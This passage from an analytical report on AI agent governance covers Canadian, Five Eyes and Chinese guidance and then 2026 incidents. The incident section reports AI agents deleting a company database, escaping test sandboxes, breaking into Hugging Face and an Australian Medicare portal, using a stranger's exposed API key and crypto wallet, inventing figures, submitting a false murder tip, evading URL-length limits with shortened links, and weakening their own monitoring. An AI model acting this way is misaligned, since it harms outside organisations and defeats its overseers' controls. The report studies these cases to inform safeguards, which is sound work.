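Canada published its own version of the guidance in July and revised it in September. The original guidance recommends adopting agents "with security in mind", whereas the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) recommends adopting them "cautiously by carefully assessing" their use. The Canadian wording is slightly more restrictive, but the substance is the same, including the advice against broad access and the limit to low-risk tasks.

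Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the original guidance. The emphasis on privileges is consistent with earlier advice from the centre's David C to assume that some prompt injections will succeed. The joint guidance also refers readers to the British government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI and to ETSI EN 304 223, the European standard developed from it.

EN 304 223 is the successor to TS 104 223, the specification that David C linked to. The Five Eyes agencies list the standard only as a further resource, so a deployer can follow their advice without adopting it. Because the standard states requirements an assessor can check, it is easier to put into a contract than a set of over 100 recommendations. But it covers AI systems in general, so a retailer could require its supplier to meet EN 304 223 and add its own terms on matters particular to agents, such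 as expiry dates for delegated authority.

### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The agencies' strictest advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they don't define either term. An $18 refund is low-risk, but the support agent also reads names and addresses, which many organisations would class as sensitive. On a strict reading, the retailer could not use an agent to answer customers, though it could use one to count anonymous complaints.

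That would forgo much of the benefit. In making the case for its standards initiative, NIST argued that agents are useful because they can reach real systems and data. Many deployers have also already gone further. Bank of Singapore's agents help to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and the agencies open their guidance by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

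The guidance is not entirely consistent about limiting agents to low-risk tasks. Its introduction sets that limit, while its conclusion tells organisations to begin with such tasks and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The advice on high-stakes approvals would also have little purpose if agents never took high-stakes actions. The limit therefore makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent ban. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) itself encouraged organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI to improve their cyber security.

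Whether the retailer should go beyond the starting point depends on how much it could lose. If an employee on $25 an hour spends a minute approving each of 10,000 refund requests a month, the approvals cost about $4,200. If the average refund is $20, genuine refunds come to at most about $6,700 a day, so the retailer could let the agent pay refunds without approval up to a daily cap of $10,000. An attack that used up the whole cap would have to succeed about once every ten weeks to cancel the saving. The retailer can reduce the loss further with limits for each order and each customer. The objection to the agencies' advice is therefore strong for refunds.

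It is weaker for the customer database because a refund cap does not limit the harm from a leak. The retailer should therefore not give the agent access to the full customer list, even if wider access would make the agent more helpful.

The case for the agencies' advice is strongest for the readers they mainly had in mind, operators of critical systems such as those in water plants and hospitals. A mistaken command there can injure people, and no spending cap limits that harm. An operator that already has an agent in such a system can apply the advice on gradual deployment in reverse. It can remove the agent's ability to change settings, let it recommend actions to an engineer, and restore the wider access only after tests support it.

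## China's policy and security guidelines for agents, May to July 2026

On 8 May 2026, one week after the Five Eyes agencies advised organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, China published a policy for using agents in almost every part of its economy. The policy, titled Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). On 1 July, a standards committee followed with security guidelines for anyone who deploys an agent. Neither text sets its own penalties, but older Chinese rules on generative AI do, and they already apply to many agents.

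Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes an English translation of the Opinions. The Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition doesn't mention language models, so it also covers the cleaning and warehouse robots mentioned later. The Opinions then set out four principles: agents should be safe and controllable, they should develop in an orderly way within existing law, innovation should drive the work, and practical use should drive it too.

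### The four groups of measures

The Opinions have 38 numbered points, half of them about applications.

| Group | Points | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 4 | Better models and developer tools, technical standards, a possible platform for registering agents |
| Security | 10 | Limits on decisions and behaviour, supply-chain security, graded regulation, self-regulation |
| Applications | 19 | Uses in research, industry, shopping, public welfare and government |
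| Industry | 5 | Open-source projects, app stores for agents, pilot schemes, help for firms that expand abroad |

The registration platform would record an agent's identity, abilities, developer and certificates. If China builds it, a retailer could look up a courier's agent before acting on its messages. That would help the retailer detect impostors, though a registered agent can still pass on an injected instruction.

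On security, the authorities want developers to build fixed rules into agents, and people and software to work together to review, intercept and block harmful actions. They also suggest using blockchains, shared records that are hard to alter, to trace what agents did in important settings. A blockchain can show that nobody changed a log entry, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. The retailer would get most of the benefit from an ordinary log that its support team can't edit.

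The Chinese authorities don't want agents to use human-like behaviour to exploit people or make them emotionally dependent, especially children and the elderly. A support agent could do this without exceeding its permissions, for example by pleading with a lonely customer to keep a subscription. This concern hardly appears in the Western frameworks.

### Decisions for the user, for the agent with permission, and for the agent alone

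The sixth point distinguishes between decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent may not go beyond what the user authorised.

The authorities give no examples and no test for sorting decisions into the three kinds. They also don't define "user", which in the retailer's case could mean the customer in the chat or the retailer itself. The table shows one reasonable way to apply the three kinds to each.

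| Kind of decision | If the user is the customer | If the user is the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Whether to take a voucher in place of a refund | Whether to raise the $50 limit |
| Agent acts with authorisation | Changing the delivery address on an order | Paying a refund above $50 |
| Agent acts alone | Looking up that customer's order | Paying a refund of up to $50 |

The customer can't have the final say over a refund, since it is the retailer's money. The sixth point makes more sense for a personal assistant that shops or books travel for its owner. The authorities probably had such assistants in mind, because the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) mentions phone assistants before any other product. A business that deploys an agent for strangers has to work out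 for itself whose authorisation each action needs.

The final say also means little once an action can't be undone. If the agent pays a refund and reports it a minute later, the retailer has its right to know but can no longer decide whether to pay. The harness could hold each refund for an hour so that an employee can cancel it. Customers would barely notice, because card refunds usually take days. Emails would need a similar delay or approval before they are sent.

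It is also unclear how long an authorisation lasts. A customer who once ticked "let the assistant manage my orders" has arguably authorised an address change six months later, though she may have forgotten doing so. The strictest reading would require a new permission for each change, like the short-lived tokens in NIST's work on identity. A looser reading would allow the kind of standing approval that made coding agents' permission prompts so weak.

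Dayos, in Singapore's case studies, sorted tasks by how bad a mistake would be and whether someone could undo it. The Chinese scheme sorts decisions by who makes them, so a deployer still needs criteria like Dayos's to decide who should make each one.

### Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors

The CAC and each sector's regulator will determine where companies may use agents in "sensitive sectors and key industries". They will also apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls.

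Filing means giving a regulator details of a service so that officials know who is running it. Testing is more demanding, and the OCC accepts that one test before launch may not be enough if the supplier later changes the model. Recall is the least familiar of the three. A car maker can call back every car with a faulty brake, but an agent may run on thousands of customers' machines. If the supplier hosts the agent, a recall could be as simple as switching off one version. If customers have downloaded it, the supplier needs to know who they are, and they have to act on the recall. A recall also can't reverse payments the agent has already made.

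The Opinions don't list sensitive sectors, and the closest they come is a passage supporting mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. That passage doesn't mention finance, but Geopolitechs expects the strict treatment to apply to agents used in financial risk control, medical diagnosis, government approvals and the courts.

The courts are an early example of how a sector could fill in the details. 孟 and 刘 (2026) worked with a Shenzhen court and researchers at three institutions on *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to agents in the judicial system. They see a use for agents in repetitive work such as serving documents, entering data and answering simple queries. Their first worry is that core judicial powers could shift to the software, so they insist that agents only assist. For a court buying software, this guidance is much more useful than the general phrase "decisions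 reserved exclusively for users".

Binding ethics review rules already cover some high-risk agents. The rules, in force since March 2026, require outside experts to examine highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). An agent that adjusts drug doses would probably qualify, but one that handles retail refunds would not.

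#### Self-regulation for everything else

For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the authorities rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry groups to set rules. Customer service is among the applications they want to promote, but they don't assign it to either risk level. A support agent for a shop that sells mugs is presumably lower-risk, but the same agent could become higher-risk if the shop started selling medicines.

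Platform rules may be the strongest of these controls. If the retailer sells through a large online marketplace, the marketplace can remove, without a court order, an agent that misleads customers. The authorities also propose a "credit evaluation", a record of a company's conduct, with sanctions for abuses such as false advertising or hiding defects. Because the evaluation is voluntary, companies that expect a bad record have little reason to take part.

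China's AI Industry Alliance had already produced a guide of this kind in April. AIIA (2026) asks providers and users of agents like OpenClaw to make operations trustworthy, permissions controllable and risks traceable, and it includes a self-inspection checklist for deployment, use and removal. Tencent's cloud business and a research institute attached to MIIT are among its main writers. The industry's own rules are therefore fairly close to the government's, which may help firms predict what regulators will want. But Tencent's cloud business also gains when more companies use agents, so a checklist it helped write does not replace an outside inspection.

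### Whether the Opinions are binding

Secondary accounts disagree about the Opinions' legal status. *China Tightens the Reins on AI* (2026), an article by the compliance software vendor Captain Compliance, lists requirements for oversight, traceability and authorisation, and says they took effect on 15 July. Legal 500 calls the Opinions a policy document and states that China has no dedicated rules for agents. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as "high-level opinions", and *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, calls them "guidelines".

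The translated text supports Legal 500's reading. It has no start date, no deadline for companies and no penalties. Many of its points commit the government to explore, study or encourage something. Even the passage on filing and recalls directs regulators to act in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, so the legal power to order a recall has to come from a separate law or regulation.

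The July date almost certainly belongs to another rule. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), a timeline of the Opinions, lists only their adoption on 8 May. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that separate measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July. Those measures do bind companies, but they cover chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction and, according to Legal 500, exclude customer service. They do not apply to the retailer's agent as long as it handles only orders and refunds.

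The Opinions can still affect what companies do. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the Opinions are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules for pilots and wider use. If a state-owned company makes the three kinds of decision a requirement in a tender, suppliers have to meet it to win the contract.

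### The security guidelines of 1 July

The second text, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is closer to a working manual. The committee consulted on a draft from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft concerned OpenClaw-type agents, but the final version covers agents generally. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American technology trade group, says the guideline is meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents securely under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

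MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) sets out four main demands. For the retailer, they could work as follows:

1. **Assess the agent before using it.** The retailer tests the support agent for weaknesses such as injected instructions and access to other people's orders.
2. **Harden the system before deployment.** Hardening means removing easy ways in. The retailer installs security updates, changes default passwords and switches off tools that the agent doesn't need.
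3. **Control permissions throughout.** The refund tool keeps its limit and ownership check, and the retailer reviews both whenever the agent's job changes.
4. **Erase the data when the agent retires.** The retailer wipes the agent's memory, its stored credentials and any copies of customer records.

The fourth demand is the most distinctive, since most agent frameworks contain little about retirement. Read literally, it would also cover the logs, which the retailer needs if a customer disputes a refund two months later. If the retailer already stores its logs separately, it can erase everything the agent could access and keep the logs for as long as the law and likely disputes require.

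#### The running environment

MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reported that the March draft had measures for cloud security and for the supply chain. Other Chinese guidance was more specific about isolation. On 22 March, the national computer emergency response centre and an industry association advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, according to Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026). Singapore's IMDA gave similar advice in May.

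AIIA describes pilot projects in finance, manufacturing and government that go further. In these projects, organisations run the agent on their own equipment, isolate it within an internal network and give it minimal permissions. The retailer could do the same with the script that counts complaints, but not with the support agent, which has to receive messages from strangers. For the support agent, the retailer would have to rely on narrow tools and egress control.

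#### Registers, logs and outside tools

Under the March draft, according to the law firm Reed Smith, companies should define forbidden behaviour and an approval process, and log every action an agent takes. They should also keep a register of where each agent runs, who is responsible for it and what it can access. Deployers that based their procedures on the draft should check them against the 1 July version.

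The draft also dealt with "shadow agents", which employees install without permission. Suppose a buyer at the retailer puts OpenClaw on a work laptop to compare suppliers' prices. The agent has the buyer's files and passwords, and nobody has assessed it. The draft recommended scanning the internal network and its traffic logs for such agents. A scan might detect the laptop's constant traffic to a model provider, but it would miss an agent on the buyer's own phone that reads work email over a mobile connection. Reed Smith suggests banning shadow agents in the staff handbook, which at least makes it easier to discipline employees who install them.

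The Opinions call for better security when companies connect outside models, interfaces and extensions, and for a shared warning system for supply-chain problems. Such a system would have been useful in February, when Koi found hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. Reed Smith counts nearly 100 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in the major agents in the first quarter of 2026, some of which let an attacker take over an agent when its user merely visited a web page.

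#### A practice guide is not a mandatory standard

The guidelines have less legal force than MLex suggests when it writes that they "require" these steps. TC260 published them as a practice guide. *网络安全标准实践指南* (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), a draft in the same series, explains that the committee's secretariat issues such guides to publicise standards and give practical direction. Companies are legally bound by China's mandatory national standards, coded GB, where they apply. A practice guide ranks below even the recommended standards, coded GB/T.

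The guide could still matter after an accident, because the cybersecurity and personal information laws require companies to protect their systems and data. A regulator judging whether the retailer did enough will probably look at the committee's advice first.

### Older duties that apply beneath an agent

China's firmest obligations on agents come from rules written for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. These rules do not specifically address agents, but an agent that talks to the public is usually also a generative AI service.

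Whether the retailer has to file depends first on who uses the agent. Reed Smith considers that regulators are likely to treat a company offering an agent to customers, suppliers or other outsiders as providing a service to the public. The company would then have to file both its algorithm and its generative AI service. An agent that only counts complaints for the retailer's staff would not require these filings. Legal 500 describes the requirement more narrowly, as covering services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A bot that discusses broken mugs has little ability to do either, so it is arguably exempt. The retailer would be unwise to rely on that argument without asking the local regulator, because the consequences of being wrong could include closure of the service.

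Filing also limits the choice of model. Reed Smith says that in practice only Chinese companies and foreign companies with a local presence can file, and that they must review and restrict the models in their products. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* says public AI services in China work on a "local-first" principle. A foreign retailer that opens a Chinese shop may therefore have to replace its approved model with a Chinese one. It could keep the harness and the refund tool but would have to rerun its 300 test cases.

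Several other duties apply once the agent is running:

- **Content:** the provider must use lawful training data, prevent unlawful or discriminatory output and handle complaints.
- **Labels:** since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a label people can see and another in the file's metadata, with different rules for text, images, sound and video.
- **Personal information:** the retailer must tell customers how it uses their data and obtain consent. Reed Smith warns about "silent collection" by agents that work from screenshots, which capture everything on the screen even if none of it appears in the answer.
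- **Data sent abroad:** if the agent calls a model on a foreign server, each customer message may count as an export of personal data. Above certain thresholds, that requires a security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate.
- **Incidents:** Reed Smith gives the deadline for reporting a security incident as four hours after detection, and less for critical infrastructure.

The four-hour deadline is hard to meet without good logs. If the retailer discovers at 9 a.m. that the agent has emailed addresses to strangers, it has until 1 p.m. to report, and it will first want to know how many customers are affected.

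Companies that break the AI and algorithm rules risk fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), a negligible sum for a large platform. The regulator can also order a shutdown or revoke a business licence, which gives such a platform a much stronger reason to comply.

Courts have also started to decide who is liable for a wrong answer. Legal 500 describes a case in which the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, and held that a provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court expected providers to take reasonable steps to improve accuracy, offer a way to correct errors and warn clearly about the system's limits. A retailer whose agent invents a returns policy would therefore want evidence that it had tested the agent. But the case concerned text, and Reed Smith thinks existing law gives no clear answer about liability when an agent acts wrongly.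 It recommends settling liability by contract.

These duties mostly control what a model learned and what it produces. A retailer could file its service, label every reply and still connect its agent to a refund tool with no limit. Zhao (2026) also says in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier rules offered only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

### Standards and enforcement

Since the Opinions appeared, most of the visible progress has been in standards. On 29 July, TC260 opened a two-week consultation on security requirements for interactions between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. China has also published its first national documents on connecting agents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series. 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that the series covers agents' identity codes, descriptions of their abilities, and how agents find one another and call tools. 马 counts eight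 documents in the series, while Legal 500 counts seven.

马 describes the documents in the series as guidance, so Legal 500 goes too far in concluding that companies must now build permission management and traceable decisions into their agents. The documents could still become hard to avoid if big platforms adopt them, much as developers outside China adopted MCP although no law required it. A common identity code would help the retailer recognise the courier's agent, but the retailer would still have to decide what that agent may ask for.

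Enforcement has concentrated on the older duties. In April, the CAC began a national campaign against AI services that had failed to file, label their content or govern their training data properly, and in June it opened a public channel for complaints. A company that deploys an agent in China is more likely to face enforcement over a missing filing than over a badly designed approval checkpoint.

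On 8 May, the day the Opinions appeared, the State Council (China's cabinet) published a legislative plan that called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. No official draft of the AI law had appeared when Legal 500 wrote, but it expects more detailed rules on auditing agents' behaviour.

### Adoption targets and undefined categories

The Opinions are meant to spread agents as much as to control them. The CAC presents them as a way to carry out the "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 for new smart devices, agents and similar applications. In July, Chongqing set a target of more than 90% by 2030 in its five-year AI plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Both targets are hard to interpret, since a phone with a built-in assistant and an agent that approves loans could presumably both count. China Policy adds that just over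 two weeks before the Opinions came out, the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of general-purpose agents, which suggests that it sees the industry as strategically important.

There is a reasonable case for promoting and controlling agents together. Companies were already using OpenClaw widely by the spring, so waiting would have left them without advice. Wang argues that central coordination saves firms from duplicating one another's work, and that shared standards for data and connections can come first, with laws to follow once the typical risks are clearer. The authorities also want pilots and gradual rollout, much as Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

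Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way" and says it reflects a view among many Chinese experts that fears of agents escaping control wrongly assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that people can impose spending ceilings, computing quotas and access limits, and can shut an agent down. The retailer's daily refund cap shows how well such limits can work. But they work only if someone sets them and the agent can't get round them. The Opinions don't require deployers to set spending ceilings or computing quotas, and Anthropic has reported models escaping a sandbox to finish a task.

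The vague categories make this more serious. A hospital that wants an agent to schedule operations can't tell from the text whether scheduling is a sensitive use, which decisions its doctors must keep, or what a test would examine. Chinese regulators often write narrow, binding rules for a single technology. Until they do that for agents, much of the work of classifying uses falls to the same local officials and state-owned companies that are expected to raise adoption. An official with a 70% target to meet has a reason to classify doubtful cases as low-risk.

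## Incidents that tested the controls, spring to autumn 2026

By July 2026, Singapore, the Five Eyes agencies and China had all advised deployers of AI agents, but they had little public evidence of how agents fail in real use. Incidents between April and October added to that evidence. In April, a coding agent deleted a small company's database. From July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in the companies' own tests had broken into other organisations' systems or used them in ways nobody intended.

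Most frameworks are meant for a deployer like that small company, which gives an agent access to its own systems and bears the loss if something goes wrong. The laboratories were training or evaluating models, sometimes without the safeguards customers get, and their agents affected outsiders who had never agreed to deal with an agent.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the live production database those customers depended on. Some reports give the date as 25 April or 1 May, but gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a blog post from Saturday 25 April, placed the deletion on a Friday afternoon. The company's founder, Crane, dated it to the afternoon before the post in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed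 in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had misinterpreted a routine task, according to the OECD's incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). It sent Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, a single command that deleted the database and all backups of that storage volume within nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote a confession, which is poor evidence of the cause because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong.

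The agent's access explains more of what happened, because the agent must have had a credential that could delete live data, which routine coding work rarely needs. The deletion also took only nine seconds, too little time for a person to approve or cancel it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* adds that Railway's interface wiped the backups after the main database. Backups that the same command deletes protect against a broken disk but not against a mistaken deletion. A sandbox on the programmer's computer would not have prevented the deletion if it let the agent connect to Railway with that credential.

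PocketOS discovered the loss without sophisticated monitoring, and Crane published an account the next day. The OECD's entry, which is labelled "AI generated", refers to a 30-hour outage. However, Crane described the post as a 30-hour timeline of events, so the length of the outage is uncertain.

Crane publicly blamed the companies behind the tools as well as the agent, and the press initially reported that months of customer data had been lost. Other deployers can guard against a similar loss without deciding who was at fault. The retailer could keep a daily copy of its order history in a separate account whose credentials no agent can access. It would then lose at most a day's orders to a similar command. It could also choose a cloud provider that waits two days before carrying out any deletion.

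### Break-outs from the laboratories' tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI had asked them to complete a benchmark that measured their maximum ability in cyber attacks. During the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the incident the most severe the company had seen, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

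Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of its own cyber security tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did not have to break out of the test environment because a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a later total of four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models were running without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what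 the models could do without those safeguards.

Testing the restriction by trying to break it, as IMDA advises OpenClaw users to do, would probably have exposed the open connection before the tests began. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain everything, as Anthropic found in its later assessment that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The company gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

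Anthropic also added a runtime control to its tests, a classifier described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic separately searched recent tests that had used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This fits Anthropic's experience with its products, where widely used isolation components held up better than the software around them.

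### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack uncovered more incidents, including one from a month before the attack. On 18 June, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent went to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, where researchers normally look up aggregated figures.

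When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks and opened public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both descriptions are fair, since the harm was small but the agent had overridden a clear refusal on someone else's system.

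Least privilege in its usual form would not have prevented this, because nobody had given the agent a credential for the portal and its job was only to read public statistics. OpenAI lacked a control on how the agent could use the open web after a site refused it. A tool that only fetched published pages would have limited the agent more than a general connection did, although flaws in a website can weaken any such limit. The portal also ran on an old system, and Australia's monitoring missed the intrusion. Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

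OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 30 days later by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate five days after that, on 15 September, and Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, citing emails and text messages.

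Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days of OpenAI's delay. The next 30 days depended on a decision about whom to tell and how quickly. A company can settle this in advance by naming a responsible person and setting a deadline. Albanese objected to the 30-day delay in particular. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also told Altman of the government's "extreme concern".

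Afterwards the government ordered a forensic investigation and a review of its procedures, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. OpenAI says it responded to its incidents by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extending its monitoring to all of that traffic.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

On 16 September, OpenAI began to publish such cases regularly, releasing the first six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means that a model fails to follow instructions, or acts in a way that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most had occurred in May or June. The four cases added that week were all from June,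 but OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September.

Many of the tasks were ordinary. In one case, an agent was looking for public data on a government website that OpenAI did not name, according to Forlini. When the site blocked its request, the agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a test. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent some of them on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September.

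IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes two smaller cases that resemble everyday office work. One model, given a routine question about earnings in a Californian county, found an exposed API key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented them and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. Another model correctly worked out the answer to a question about large lakes, but its instructions required a web citation, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to cite.

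The missing controls varied. In the API key and wallet incidents, the agent used a credential that someone else had left exposed, so even a careful register of the agent's own credentials would not have listed it. A spending limit on the agent's account would not have applied to a stranger's wallet. A control on outgoing requests could have stopped both actions if it checked what each request did as well as where it went.

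The written reasoning also offered a chance to intervene. A monitor that read "funds could be stolen anytime" before a payment should have paused the agent. OpenAI had an automated grader in the hospital case, but it was meant to mark the research and did not consistently treat the bypass as a problem. That may do lasting damage during training, because a model that earns a good mark by getting round a block is more likely to do so again. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, suspects that graders had rewarded successful cheating before the Hugging Face attack. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Some agents have also weakened their own monitoring.

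The number 19 is a poor guide to how often any of this happens. OpenAI chooses cases for what they can teach and gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge its assumptions about safety, so a hundred repeats of a familiar fault might produce one report or none. One of the first six reports covers 27 summaries in which a model had inserted unrelated instructions for itself. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes the company's warning that the reports are not comprehensive and do not show how frequent misalignment is.

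Outsiders also found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a basic attack on a US Department of Education website. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases.

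Some publicity, however, overstated the problem. OpenAI told WVIA that notifying an organisation does not mean a security incident occurred. Most of the activity it had reviewed by late September was agents reading public pages to answer questions. Its models had visited two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, for example, and the company found no use of credentials or private data there. Three other Australian sites initially appeared among those possibly affected by the Medicare agent, but Marles later described the activity on them as entirely normal. A list of every website that an agent visited "unexpectedly" would therefore exaggerate the problem, although a list of only confirmed attacks would miss some of it.

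### Anthropic's report of 9 October

Anthropic's report of 9 October covered less severe events, in which Claude had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence". The best-known case began on 18 July with an automated test of Claude Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police form for information about an unsolved murder.

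Claude filled in the form and sent it. In the tip, it wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude had been producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. Claude's intent matters for deciding how to retrain the model, but a detective who received the tip could not have known that it was example content.

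Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). A clearer instruction would have helped, but another case in the same report suggests it might not have been enough. In that test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model still submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A browser tool that blocked all form submissions would have prevented them in both tests.

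A filter on the police site marked the tip as spam and kept it from reaching the department's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police found no breach of their systems but called the delay "unacceptable". In the statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), they demanded stronger safeguards against incidents that affect city systems without the city's knowledge.

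Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* goes through the other cases:

- **A university's analysis tool:** Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error, found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands and finish its calculations.
- **A government form:** an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form.
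- **Data behind a fee:** Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying, by using access tokens that the websites gave to every visitor's browser.
- **Shortened web addresses:** several models used free link-shortening services to get round a length limit that Anthropic had set as a safeguard on some of its tools.

Anthropic's agents also filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. All were incomplete, and officials did not process them.

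The link-shortening case is the most useful for deployers who write their own controls. Anthropic had limited URL length to block certain unwanted actions, such as injection attacks. The models complied with the limit but used shortened links to reach the long URLs. A deployer that sets such a rule should check the final destination of a request as well as the URL the agent supplies.

Anthropic ended the test that had produced the false tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having previously done so only for cyber security and some other high-risk tests. The suspension lasts until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic tried its new measures on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. This check was necessary but fairly easy to pass, because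 the company already knew what those cases looked like. It is weaker evidence that the measures would stop an agent that finds a different way round a restriction.

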